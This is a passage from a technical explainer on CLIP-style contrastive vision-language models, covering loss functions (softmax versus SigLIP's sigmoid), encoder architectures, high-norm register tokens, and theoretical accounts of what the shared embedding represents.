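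Wang and Liu argue that pushing similar examples apart damages the structure of the embedding space, and that a high scale increases the damage. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, networks trained at a scale of 5 grouped similar images together, while those trained at 14.3 spread them out more evenly. CLIP's scale is far above both values by the end of training. But about a tenth of the false pairs in CIFAR-10 contain two images of the same class. That share must be much lower for most concepts in a varied collection of web images, so the damage to CLIP is probably smaller.

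### Where the method came from

Sohn (2016) introduced using the rest of the batch as false pairs in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective*. The usual method at the time, the triplet loss, compared an image with one other image of the same class and one of a different class. Training was slow because most randomly chosen images from other classes were already so far from the first image that the network learned nothing from them. Comparing each of *N* images with *N* others would have required the network to process *N*(*N* + 1) images per step. Sohn reduced this to 2*N* by drawing *N* pairs and reusing each pair's second image as a false match for the first image in every other pair. On a dataset of 333 car models, accuracy was 70.2% with the triplet loss, 83.2% with the triplet loss and a search for hard examples, and 88.4% with Sohn's method.

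Sohn used class labels to ensure that every pair in a batch came from a different class, which rules out false negatives. CLIP has no such labels, so it can't rule them out this way. Sohn also did not fix the length of the embeddings, because capping their dot products at 1 made training difficult. CLIP fixes the length but multiplies the dot products by a learned scale, which removes the difficulty.

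*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) popularised the loss under the name InfoNCE and showed that the score that minimises it estimates how much more likely a sample is in a given context than in general. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues adopted the loss for ConVIRT, with adjustable weights on the image-to-text and text-to-image losses. CLIP weights the two equally.

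Radford and colleagues attribute some of their other simplifications of ConVIRT to the size of their dataset. With so many pairs, they weren't very worried that the network would memorise its training data, and preventing this is one reason to alter images during training. They kept only a random square crop. The alterations they dropped could have affected what the network learned. Changing an image's colours can teach a network to ignore colour, although a caption may mention a red car, and flipping an image reverses any writing in it. ConVIRT also picked one sentence at random from each report, a step Radford and colleagues dropped because many of CLIP's texts are only one sentence long.

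CLIP uses a linear map from each encoder's output to the shared space. Radford and colleagues saw no difference in training efficiency between this map and a nonlinear one, and suspected that nonlinear maps suit the details of image-only training. The linear map is convenient for interpretability because every direction in the shared space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of the encoder's final outputs.

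### SigLIP's sigmoid loss

In CLIP's loss, the probability of each pair depends on all the other pairs in its row or column. Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed this dependence in SigLIP. Their loss is a separate yes-or-no question for each combination of image and text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\alpha s_{ij}+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

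The label *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and *b* is a bias that the network learns along with the scale α. (The formula printed by Zhai and colleagues gives *b* the opposite sign, but their starting value of −10 only makes sense with the sign in their code, which is the one used here.)

The bias compensates for the fact that false pairs far outnumber true ones. At the start of training, similarities are close to 0, so without a bias the model would give every combination a 50% probability of being a true pair. In a batch of 32,768, the false pairs would then contribute a loss of about 22,700 per image, and the first updates would mostly lower all the scores. With a bias of −10, each combination starts at a probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true frequency of 1 in 32,768, and the loss per image is about 11.5. In a test with smaller batches, the bias raised ImageNet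 accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

The gradient is still the predicted probability minus the target, times the scale, so hard false pairs still get the largest gradients among false pairs. But the probabilities in a row no longer have to sum to 1. With a scale of 100 and a bias of −26, the three similarities in the earlier example would give 98%, 27% and 0.2%. Raising every similarity in the table by 0.1 changes SigLIP's loss but not CLIP's, because CLIP's softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. A SigLIP score can therefore indicate whether a text fits an image without any other texts for comparison.

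Removing the softmax also saves memory. Computing CLIP's loss requires the total of each complete row and column, while SigLIP's loss is just a sum over image-text pairs. Each processor can therefore compare its own images with a few texts, add the losses to a running total and pass the texts to the next processor, so no processor has to store the full table. Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs on four of Google's TPU chips with the sigmoid loss, compared with 2,048 with the softmax.

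"Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training" also compares models trained with each loss on the same data. The sigmoid models were more accurate at batch sizes below 32,000, and the difference shrank as batches grew. The sigmoid loss worked best at a batch size of 32,000 and the softmax loss at 98,000, and the sigmoid was slightly more accurate when each was at its best. It was also more robust when some of the images or texts were deliberately corrupted. These experiments support a modest advantage for the sigmoid. The released models differ much more, with SigLIP's ViT-B/16 scoring 76.2% on ImageNet and OpenAI's scoring 68.3%, but they were also trained on different data.

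### SigLIP 2 and other recent encoders

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept the sigmoid loss in *SigLIP 2* and added several other objectives, including captioning, which OpenAI had given up. During training, they attached a text decoder to the image encoder's outputs for separate patches of the image, and gave its loss the same weight as the sigmoid loss. The decoder had to caption the whole image, find the region that matches a phrase, and describe a given region. They discarded the decoder after training, but its loss had already affected the image encoder's weights.

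The last 20% of training added two objectives that use no text. In self-distillation, the encoder receives a small part of an image and has to match the output of a "teacher" that receives the whole image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the encoder's earlier weights. In masked prediction, half of the image's patches are hidden from the encoder, which has to match the teacher's outputs for those patches. Both objectives are meant to improve how the network represents each part of an image, since the sigmoid loss applies only to the embedding of the whole image.

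Tschannen and colleagues added a final training stage for their smallest models, in which a stronger model helped choose the training examples. At each step, both models scored a pool of about 64,000 pairs, and the most "learnable" half became the batch.

SigLIP 2 outperformed SigLIP at every model size. With 256-pixel images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 80.5% to 82.5% for ViT-L/16. The training data also changed, to a mixture in which 10% of the pairs came from non-English web pages, so these gains can't be attributed to any one objective.

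Both losses remain in use. *ITO* (2026), which trains on several views of each image and text, and Meta's MetaCLIP keep CLIP's symmetric softmax loss. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) uses a sigmoid loss with several captions per image, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends the sigmoid loss to video and audio with a single shared encoder. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive training on images and text, without extra objectives, could produce features good enough for captioning and locating objects, but that the best features were in the network's middle layers, not its final output.

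*LeVLJEPA* (2026) removes the false pairs altogether. Without them, a method needs another way to stop the encoders from giving every input the same vector, such as a loss term that controls how the embeddings are distributed.

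## The architecture: from pixels to the shared embedding, and where the units are

The contrastive loss uses only the final embeddings, so it works with any network that turns an image into a vector. OpenAI trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, vision transformers and modified ResNets. These have different internal parts, so "neuron" refers to a different kind of unit in each.

### One image through ViT-B/32

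*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes images with a network designed for text. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent words or parts of words in text and square patches of the image in a vision transformer. Cutting an image of *H* by *W* pixels into patches of *P* by *P* gives *HW*/*P*² tokens. In the name ViT-B/32, "B" stands for "Base", the model size, and 32 is the patch width in pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 7 × 7, or 49, patches.

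Each patch has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A learned linear map converts these into a vector of 768 numbers, the width of the network. The encoder puts one more token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image and ends up as the image's embedding. The encoder also adds a learned vector to each of the 50 tokens to mark its position, since nothing else in the sequence shows where a patch came from.

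Radford and colleagues followed this design closely but added a layer normalisation before the first layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by the coordinates' standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by one learned number and adds another.

The tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens and has 12 heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head calculates weights that sum to 1 over all 50 tokens. It uses these weights to average 64-number summaries of the tokens, then maps the result back to 768 numbers. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies an activation function to each, and maps them back to 768. The 3,072 values in the middle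 are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, the encoder normalises the class token and maps it to the 512 numbers of the embedding. It makes no further use of the patch tokens. ViT-L/14, the largest of OpenAI's vision transformers, works the same way with these sizes:

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in a 224-pixel image | 49 | 256 |
| Numbers per patch | 3,072 | 588 |
| Width | 768 | 1,024 |
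| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Embedding | 512 | 768 |

Radford and colleagues don't list the MLP sizes, so the figures here are the ones Dosovitskiy and colleagues give for the same widths. These sizes match a copy of CLIP's code in Backprop, a Python library, where the MLP is four times as wide as the tokens.

### The residual stream as a sum

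Attention and the MLP never replace a token's vector. Each takes a normalised copy of it as input and adds its output to the original. The class token's final vector is therefore its starting vector plus everything the layers added, and for ViT-B/32 the embedding *e* is:

$$e=P\,\mathrm{LN}\left(x_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12}a_{\ell,h}+m_\ell\right)\right)$$

Here *x*₀ is the class token's starting vector, *a* with subscripts ℓ and *h* is the output of head *h* in layer ℓ, *m*ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP, LN is the final layer normalisation and *P* is the linear map to the shared space. The sum has 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. For ViT-L/14, the sum has 409 terms.

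The final normalisation is the only non-linear step in the formula, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms together. But for a given image the standard deviation is a known number, so dividing the total by it is the same as dividing each term. The image's embedding is then exactly a sum of one vector per term, plus a constant. Each vector lies in the space shared with text, so researchers can compare a single head's output with embedded phrases.

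The class token starts as the same vector for every image, and the MLPs act on one token at a time. Any information about the image in the embedding must therefore reach the class token through attention. An MLP neuron that is active on a patch can affect the embedding only if an attention head in a later layer uses the neuron's output from that patch.

The sum shows only what each part adds directly. An early layer's output is also part of the input to every later layer, so a head in layer 3 that adds little to the sum may still matter a great deal by changing what the heads in layer 10 do.

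### The modified ResNets and attention pooling

A ResNet is a convolutional network made of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. OpenAI started from the standard ResNet-50 and made several changes, two of which affect the network's units.

The first is antialiased pooling. Convolutional networks shrink the grid as they process an image, and the usual ResNet does this by skipping positions. Suppose one row of a channel is 1, 0, 1, 0. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, but if the image shifts by one position, the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the result is 0, 0. CLIP's ResNets average neighbouring values instead, which gives 0.5, 0.5 in both cases. In a copy of the code in imaginAIry, an open-source image generator, every convolution within a block moves one position at a time, so only average pooling shrinks the grid there.

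The second change is at the end of the network. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of activations. A standard ResNet averages each channel over its 49 positions. CLIP instead uses attention pooling, a single attention layer with only one query, the vector that determines the attention weights. This query is computed from the average of all the positions. The layer's output is the image embedding.

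Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, wrote this step as a sum, which makes it easier to see how a neuron in the last convolutional layer affects the embedding. With average pooling followed by a linear map, neuron *n* would contribute its mean activation times one fixed vector. With attention pooling, it contributes:

$$r^{n}=\sum_{h}\left(\sum_{i}a_i^{h}\,z_i^{n}\right)w^{n,h}$$

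The activation of neuron *n* at position *i* is *z*, the weight that head *h* gives to that position is *a*, and *w* is a fixed vector for each neuron and head pair. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else. If head A gives that position a weight of 0.5 and head B gives it 0.01, the neuron contributes about 5 times its vector for head A and 0.1 times its vector for head B. In another image the weights might be reversed, and the same activation would push the embedding in a different direction. If no head gives the position much weight, the activation has little effect on the embedding.

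Knowing how strongly a neuron responds to an image isn't enough to know what it does to the embedding. Bu and Gandelsman tested this in RN50x16, one of the larger ResNets, which scores 70.7% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when they restricted each neuron's contribution to a single direction, and to 70.0% when they allowed four. Restricting each pair of a neuron and a head to a single direction did not reduce accuracy. That follows from the formula, since a pair's contribution is always a multiple of the same *w*, whereas the drop for whole neurons is an empirical finding about how much the heads differ. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies, and its pairing with one of the heads contributes most for butterflies on clothing. The images for which a pair contributes most can still include unrelated ones.

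The residual sum doesn't apply to the ResNets. Each of their blocks adds its output to its input and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If a value starts at 3, one block adds −5, and the next adds 4, a plain sum gives 2, but with the ReLU the value goes from 3 to 0 and then to 4. Only the last convolutional layer and the pooling layer can be written as a sum, so methods that split a vision transformer's output by layer don't work on a CLIP ResNet.

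### The text encoder

The text encoder is also a transformer. The basic version has 63 million parameters, 12 layers, a width of 512 and 8 attention heads per layer. It converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 words and word fragments, with a maximum of 76 tokens. Markers show where the text starts and stops.

The text encoder uses a causal mask, so each token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "a dog on a beach", the vector for "dog" is the same whether the next words are "on a beach" or "in a kitchen". Only the end marker can take information from the whole text, so its vector, after layer normalisation and a linear map, becomes the text's embedding. Matching images with captions doesn't require a causal mask. Radford and colleagues kept it so that they could start from an existing language model or add a language-modelling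 objective, but they left both for later work.

CLIP models with larger image encoders have wider text encoders, but not deeper ones. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that performance depended less on the text encoder's capacity than on the image encoder's, but gives no figures for this. The text encoder's capacity might matter more for tasks that depend on word order.

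### The eight models

OpenAI trained five ResNets and three vision transformers. Three of the ResNets, RN50x4, RN50x16 and RN50x64, are named for how many times more computation they need than ResNet-50. Radford and colleagues divided the extra computation equally among more channels, more blocks and larger images.

| Model | Image size | Depth | Width | Embedding | Text encoder width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
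| RN50 | 224 | 16 blocks | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 |
| RN101 | 224 | 33 blocks | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 26 blocks | 2,560 | 640 | 640 |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 40 blocks | 3,072 | 768 | 768 |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 64 blocks | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 12 layers | 768 | 512 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 12 layers | 768 | 512 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 24 layers | 1,024 | 768 | 768 |

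For the ResNets, the width is the number of channels in the last convolutional layer. Training RN50x64 took 18 days on 592 V100 graphics processors, or about 10,700 processor-days. Training ViT-L/14 took 12 days on 256 V100s, or about 3,100 processor-days. Radford and colleagues then trained ViT-L/14 for one more pass through the data with 336-pixel images, which give 576 patches instead of 256. This version performed best and scored 76.2% on ImageNet.

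### Where the units are

Researchers can look for units in several places, and the numbers differ widely.

| Place | RN50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels of the last convolutional layer | 2,048 | none | none |
| MLP neurons, all layers | none | 36,864 | 98,304 |
| Attention heads, all layers | pooling layer only | 144 | 384 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | none | 768 | 1,024 |
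| Embedding coordinates | 1,024 | 512 | 768 |

Of these, only the ResNet channels and MLP neurons have their own activation function, so they are the most likely to be individually meaningful. A head outputs a vector rather than a single number. ViT-B/32 also has only 144 heads, so each must handle many concepts for the heads together to cover what CLIP recognises.

A unit usually has many activations per image. A channel in RN50's last layer has 49, one for each position, and an MLP neuron in ViT-B/32 has 50, one for each token. To rank images by how much they activate a neuron, a researcher must reduce these to one number, such as the maximum, the mean or the value at the class token. An image that activates the neuron strongly in only one small patch would rank high by the maximum and low by the mean, so two studies of the same neuron could collect different images. In the last layer of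 a vision transformer, only an MLP neuron's activation at the class token can affect the embedding.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch tokens don't represent their patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that maps of where a vision transformer attends often show bright spots on empty background. The tokens at these spots have a very high norm, or vector length. In DINOv2, the image-only Meta model they mainly analysed, about 2% of tokens were affected, and their norms were about ten times as high as usual. The patches at these positions closely resembled their neighbours, so the network would lose little information by discarding their content.

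Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. They identified the type of aircraft in a picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from a high-norm one. The researchers concluded that large networks learn to reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

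Their remedy was to train networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded at the end of the encoder. This eliminated the high-norm patch tokens. It also worked for a ViT-B/16 trained with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 59.9% to 60.1%. On one object-finding dataset, registers raised DINOv2's score from 35.3% to 55.4% but lowered OpenCLIP's from 38.8% to 37.1%, so the benefit for CLIP is mainly cleaner attention maps.

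The number of such tokens in a model depends on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm cut-off of 150 for DINOv2 by looking at the distribution of norms, which had two separate peaks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but it labels 2% of tokens as outliers even in a model where no token has an unusually large norm.

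Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the neurons that produce the high norms. They worked mainly on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and measured the norms after each part of each layer for 1,000 images. The high norms first appeared after the MLP of layer 6. They found that fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. They then searched layers 0 to 5 for the ten neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm positions, and called these register neurons.

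High activation at the high-norm patches is only a correlation, so they tested whether these neurons determine where the high norms appear. They picked a patch at random, gave each register neuron its highest activation there and set it to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch acquired the high norm and drew the class token's attention, and the other patches lost theirs. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when they received the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on what a neuron writes to the residual stream as well as on how active it is, and several register neurons write unusually large values to the same few coordinates.

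The network needs this storage, since setting the register neurons to zero everywhere reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When Jiang and colleagues moved the activity to an extra, untrained token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3% and the high norms left the patches. They also applied the method to OpenAI's own CLIP, using images of objects with a wrong label written on top. The writing misled CLIP in 50.5% of cases, but in only 7.5% after they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing. Covering the writing up had about the same effect (7.6%), which is good evidence that a high-norm token loses the content of its patch.

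Units are usually named by the patches that activate them most, which can be misleading for register neurons. Those patches are plain background, so someone might call one a "blank sky" neuron. The intervention suggests that the neuron instead marks a place for the network to store information, and that it can do so on any patch. Attention maps can mislead in a similar way, because a head that attends to an empty corner may be collecting information about the whole image from there. Jiang and colleagues looked only at neurons, and attention layers or position vectors may also contribute to the high norms.

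### Useful features in the middle layers

The embedding also leaves out much of what the encoder represents in its intermediate layers. Bolya and colleagues froze Perception Encoder, Meta's 50-layer CLIP-style model, and tested the patch tokens from individual layers on several tasks. They did the same with other encoders, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Tracking means following an object through a video, and segmentation means labelling every pixel. Depth results are reported as errors, so lower is better.

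| Task | ViT-L/14, best layer | ViT-L/14, last layer | Perception Encoder, best layer | Perception Encoder, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 39.4 (layer 17) | 37.1 | 56.8 (layer 32) | 42.8 |
| Segmentation | 39.4 (layer 19) | 38.3 | 41.5 (layer 44) | 38.6 |
| Depth error | 0.366 (layer 19) | 0.397 | 0.249 (layer 39) | 0.309 |

The last layer was never the best, but the gap was much smaller in OpenAI's model. A language model connected to Perception Encoder also did better with layer 47 than with layer 50, particularly on questions about documents and charts, where it scored 65.9 versus 56.6.

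High-norm tokens seem to explain the tracking result. Up to layer 32, each of Perception Encoder's tokens attends mostly to its surroundings. At layer 33, several background tokens become "global" tokens that every other token attends to. The tracking test compares patches directly, with no trained component that could learn to ignore the global tokens, and its score peaks just before they appear. Segmentation and depth peak well after layer 33, so the information collected in the global tokens must help those tasks, or at least not harm them.

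Bolya and colleagues describe the later layers as a decoder that assembles information about the whole image for the final embedding. The decline also occurs without contrastive training. AIMv2, which learned by captioning, fell on tracking from 54.7 at its best layer to 29.3 at its last, though the larger of two DINOv2 models didn't fall at all. Some decline in the patch tokens is unsurprising in OpenAI's vision transformers, because the embedding comes from the class token alone, so nothing the last layer adds to the patch tokens affects the loss. A neuron in layer 17 of ViT-L/14 may therefore represent exactly where an object's edge is, even if no direction in the embedding does.

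## What theory predicts about the learned representation

With unlimited training data and encoders that could compute any score, a single set of image-text similarity scores would minimize CLIP's contrastive loss. These ideal scores give some idea of what the embedding represents, but much less of what any one neuron does.

### The ideal score

Consider one row of the loss, with an image *x* and *N* texts. One text came with the image, and the others came from random pairs. The true text follows *p*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of texts for that image, and the false ones follow *p*(*y*), the distribution of texts in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text *j* is the true one is:

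$$P(j\text{ is true})=\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_k r(x,y_k)},\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these true ones. CLIP predicts with a softmax, so the two agree if the scaled similarity is log *r*(*x*, *y*) plus any amount that depends only on the image, which the softmax over texts cancels. The columns give the same solution plus any amount that depends only on the text. To satisfy both, the extra amount must be a constant *C*:

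$$\alpha\,s(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text, which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives this result for CLIP's loss in the limit of very large batches.

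Suppose a dataset has only two kinds of photograph and two captions, with these joint probabilities:

| | Caption "dog" | Caption "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each photograph and each caption has a total probability of 0.5, so every combination would have a probability of 0.25 if photographs and captions were paired independently. The pointwise mutual information is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47, for a matching combination and log(0.1/0.25), or about −0.92, for a mismatch. The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, because a photograph of a dog is four times as likely to have the caption "dog" as "cat". At a logit scale of 100, this corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.014.

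Dividing by *p*(*y*) removes the effect of how common a text is. If "nice picture" goes equally well with every image, it scores 0 (plus the constant), however often people write it. To recover the probability of a label, one has to add the logarithm of its frequency to the score. Ordinary zero-shot classification leaves this term out, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common. Uesaka and colleagues include it in a classifier built from averaged text embeddings. They prove that this classifier is close to the best possible one if CLIP's scores are ideal and the texts for each class convey little about the image beyond its class. If the scores differ from the ideal by at most Δ, the classifier's expected loss changes by at most 2Δ.

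*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same solution for a loss that classifies each pair as matching or not, as SigLIP's does. The ideal score, including the bias, is then the pointwise mutual information minus log(*N* − 1), where *N* is the batch size. For a batch of 32,768, the offset is −10.4, which is close to SigLIP's starting bias.

### Why a limited dimension favours shared distinctions

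A table of CLIP's scores for many images and texts has a rank of at most *d*, because each score is a multiple of the dot product of two vectors with *d* numbers. This means that every row is a mixture of the same *d* patterns. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that such scores can't match the ideal exactly if the table of pointwise mutual information has a rank above *d* + 1. In practice, CLIP's scores are a low-rank approximation to the ideal table.

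The dog-and-cat table needs only one dimension, a "dog versus cat" direction. Adding 0.22 to every entry turns the entries into 0.69 and −0.69. If dogs have the embedding +1 and cats −1, for both photographs and captions, then multiplying the two embeddings together and scaling by 0.69 gives every shifted entry.

Now suppose the photographs also show either a beach or a kitchen, and each caption names a place as well as an animal. If captions name the right place 80% of the time, independently of the animal, the probability ratios for animal and place multiply. The product is 2.56 when both words match, 0.64 when one does and 0.16 when neither does. The logarithms are 0.94, −0.45 and −1.83, and adding a constant of 0.45 gives 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Two numbers per embedding, one for the animal and one for the place, reproduce the scores for all 16 combinations of photograph and caption.

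If captions were right about the place only 60% of the time, the place would contribute ±0.20 to a score while the animal contributed ±0.69. A model with only one dimension would have the smallest squared error if it kept the animal and dropped the place. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) applies the general result to models with two encoders. The best approximation with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* strongest patterns, and no encoder, however large, can reduce the error below what the remaining patterns contribute. CLIP's loss isn't squared error, so this is only a guide to what CLIP learns.

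The theory suggests that the embedding should have directions for distinctions that affect many captions. If no caption depends on which way a dog is facing, two photographs that differ only in this have identical rows in the ideal table, and CLIP can give them the same embedding without fitting the table any worse.

Proper names are harder to compress. Zhao and Li consider an extreme case, where each of *N* inputs matches exactly one partner and shares nothing with the others. All the patterns are then equally strong, so with 256 inputs it takes 231 dimensions to reduce the relative error to 10%. But CLIP only has to score the right text above the others, which is easier than reproducing the whole table. It can give names nearly perpendicular directions, as in superposition, and so distinguish many more names than the embedding has dimensions.

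### Concepts that add

In the example with two animals and two places, an embedding is the sum of an animal part and a place part (before CLIP scales its length to 1). Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied when this happens. They call text embeddings decomposable if they have the form

$$u(\text{dog},\text{beach})=u_0+u_{\text{dog}}+u_{\text{beach}}$$

with the same vector for "dog" whatever the place. They prove that this holds exactly when the model's probabilities for the factors are independent given any image, provided the image embeddings span the whole space. Independence given the image means that, once the photograph is known, a caption's choice of animal word gives no further information about its choice of place word. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add.

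The condition is plausible for animals and places, but it fails for some phrases. "Green house" can mean a greenhouse, so the effect of "green" depends on the noun. To handle such cases, Trager and colleagues average the embeddings of phrases that contain "green" with many different nouns, then subtract the mean embedding of all the phrases. They call the result an "ideal word".

One test of ideal words used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on MIT-States, whose labels combine 115 attributes with 245 objects. The usual zero-shot method needs 28,175 text embeddings, one per combination, while ideal words need 360 vectors, one per attribute and one per object. The table gives the accuracy for complete attribute-object pairs on MIT-States and on UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs.

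| Text vectors | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding per combination | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Separate phrases for attribute and object | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Sums of ideal words did about as well as full captions, which is good evidence that the text embeddings are roughly additive. The accuracies are low, so the test provides little evidence of how well CLIP recognises the combinations. The proof does not show that an ideal word lies along a single coordinate of the embedding, and a factor with many values, such as the 245 objects, can occupy many dimensions.

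### What the embedding keeps and discards

The loss for one row is minus the scaled similarity of the true pair, plus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The first term falls as true pairs become more similar, and the second falls as embeddings spread apart. Wang and Isola named these effects alignment and uniformity in 2020. According to *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025), they showed that with infinitely many false examples, the second term is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. A perfectly even distribution is the same in every direction, so its shape would not reveal which directions correspond to concepts.

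Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, used this form of the loss to ask which hidden variables training can recover. In their model, "content" variables have the same values in the image and the text, and "style" variables influence both but can change between them. Other variables affect only the image or only the text. They make several assumptions:

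- All the variables are continuous, and every combination of values can occur.
- The image and the text each determine their own variables exactly.
- Content matches in every pair, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
- The embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.

Under these conditions, the ideal encoders provably recover all the content and nothing else. If an embedding depended on something that differs between an image and its text, the true pair would not align perfectly. If it left out some content, the embeddings would be less spread out than they could be.

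The proof shows that the embedding is some reversible transformation of the content as a whole, which can mix the content's parts. If the content is an object's shape and position, every coordinate of the embedding may depend on both. The result therefore establishes which information the embedding contains, but not that any coordinate has a single meaning.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes with short descriptions. The text always gave the object's shape and position. It also named the object's colour, using names from varying palettes. It never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. The embedding encoded shape and position well once it had three or four dimensions. With more dimensions it also encoded the object's colour, but it mostly discarded the properties that the text never mentioned. It also kept some information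 about the text's phrasing. They attribute this to phrasing being a discrete variable, which violates their assumptions.

Web captions violate the assumptions more seriously. A caption for a photograph of a dog on a beach may mention the dog, the beach, both or neither, so hardly anything is "content" in the strict sense. Daunhawer and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make the distinction between content and style less clear. Their experiments suggest that an embedding with spare dimensions encodes anything the two sides partly share. This agrees with the ideal score, which is affected by any statistical dependence between image and text. It is reasonable to predict that CLIP's embedding represents what captions mention often enough to justify using some of its limited dimensions.

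### The modality gap

CLIP's image embeddings form one cluster on the sphere and its text embeddings form another, a separation called the "modality gap." *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Liang and colleagues with identifying it in 2022. If the embeddings were both well aligned and evenly spread, images and texts would occupy the same parts of the sphere.

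CLIP's loss can tolerate a gap because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the softmax. Suppose one dimension is spare, and every image has the value *g* in it and every text −*g*. After shrinking the other coordinates to keep each vector at length 1, a similarity *s* becomes:

$$s'=(1-g^2)\,s-g^2$$

With *g* = 0.5, similarities of 0.6 for a true pair and 0.4 for a false one become 0.2 and 0.05. The difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15, and raising the scale from 75 to 100 restores the original loss exactly. A gap therefore need not increase the loss until the scale reaches its cap.

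This explains why a gap can persist but not why training produces one, which remains unsettled. Liang and colleagues proposed that the gap begins at initialisation, because encoders with random weights each produce vectors in a narrow cone, and that training preserves it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* lists rival explanations, including insufficient training, mismatched pairs, the temperature, and captions that contain less information than the images. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that moving the two clusters together increased the loss, which suggests that training can get stuck with a gap. Other experiments in the paper ruled out both initialisation and differences in the data as the cause.

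Closing the modality gap after training doesn't reliably help. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that on ten classification datasets, shifting the image and text clusters towards each other steadily reduced the gap but eventually lowered accuracy. Adding a vector δ to every image embedding adds δ · *t* to the score of a class with text embedding *t*, before any rescaling. This amount differs between classes, so the shift favours the same few classes for every image.

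Trager and colleagues suggest treating modality as another additive factor, with opposite signs for images and texts. An embedding coordinate can therefore have a large value for every image without helping to distinguish one image from another.

### Why the embedding's coordinates are arbitrary

The loss also gives no reason for a coordinate of the embedding to have a meaning. A rotation is a matrix *R* for which *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity (this definition also includes reflections). If *R* multiplies both an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *y*, then:

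$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x^{\top}R^{\top}R\,y=x\cdot y$$

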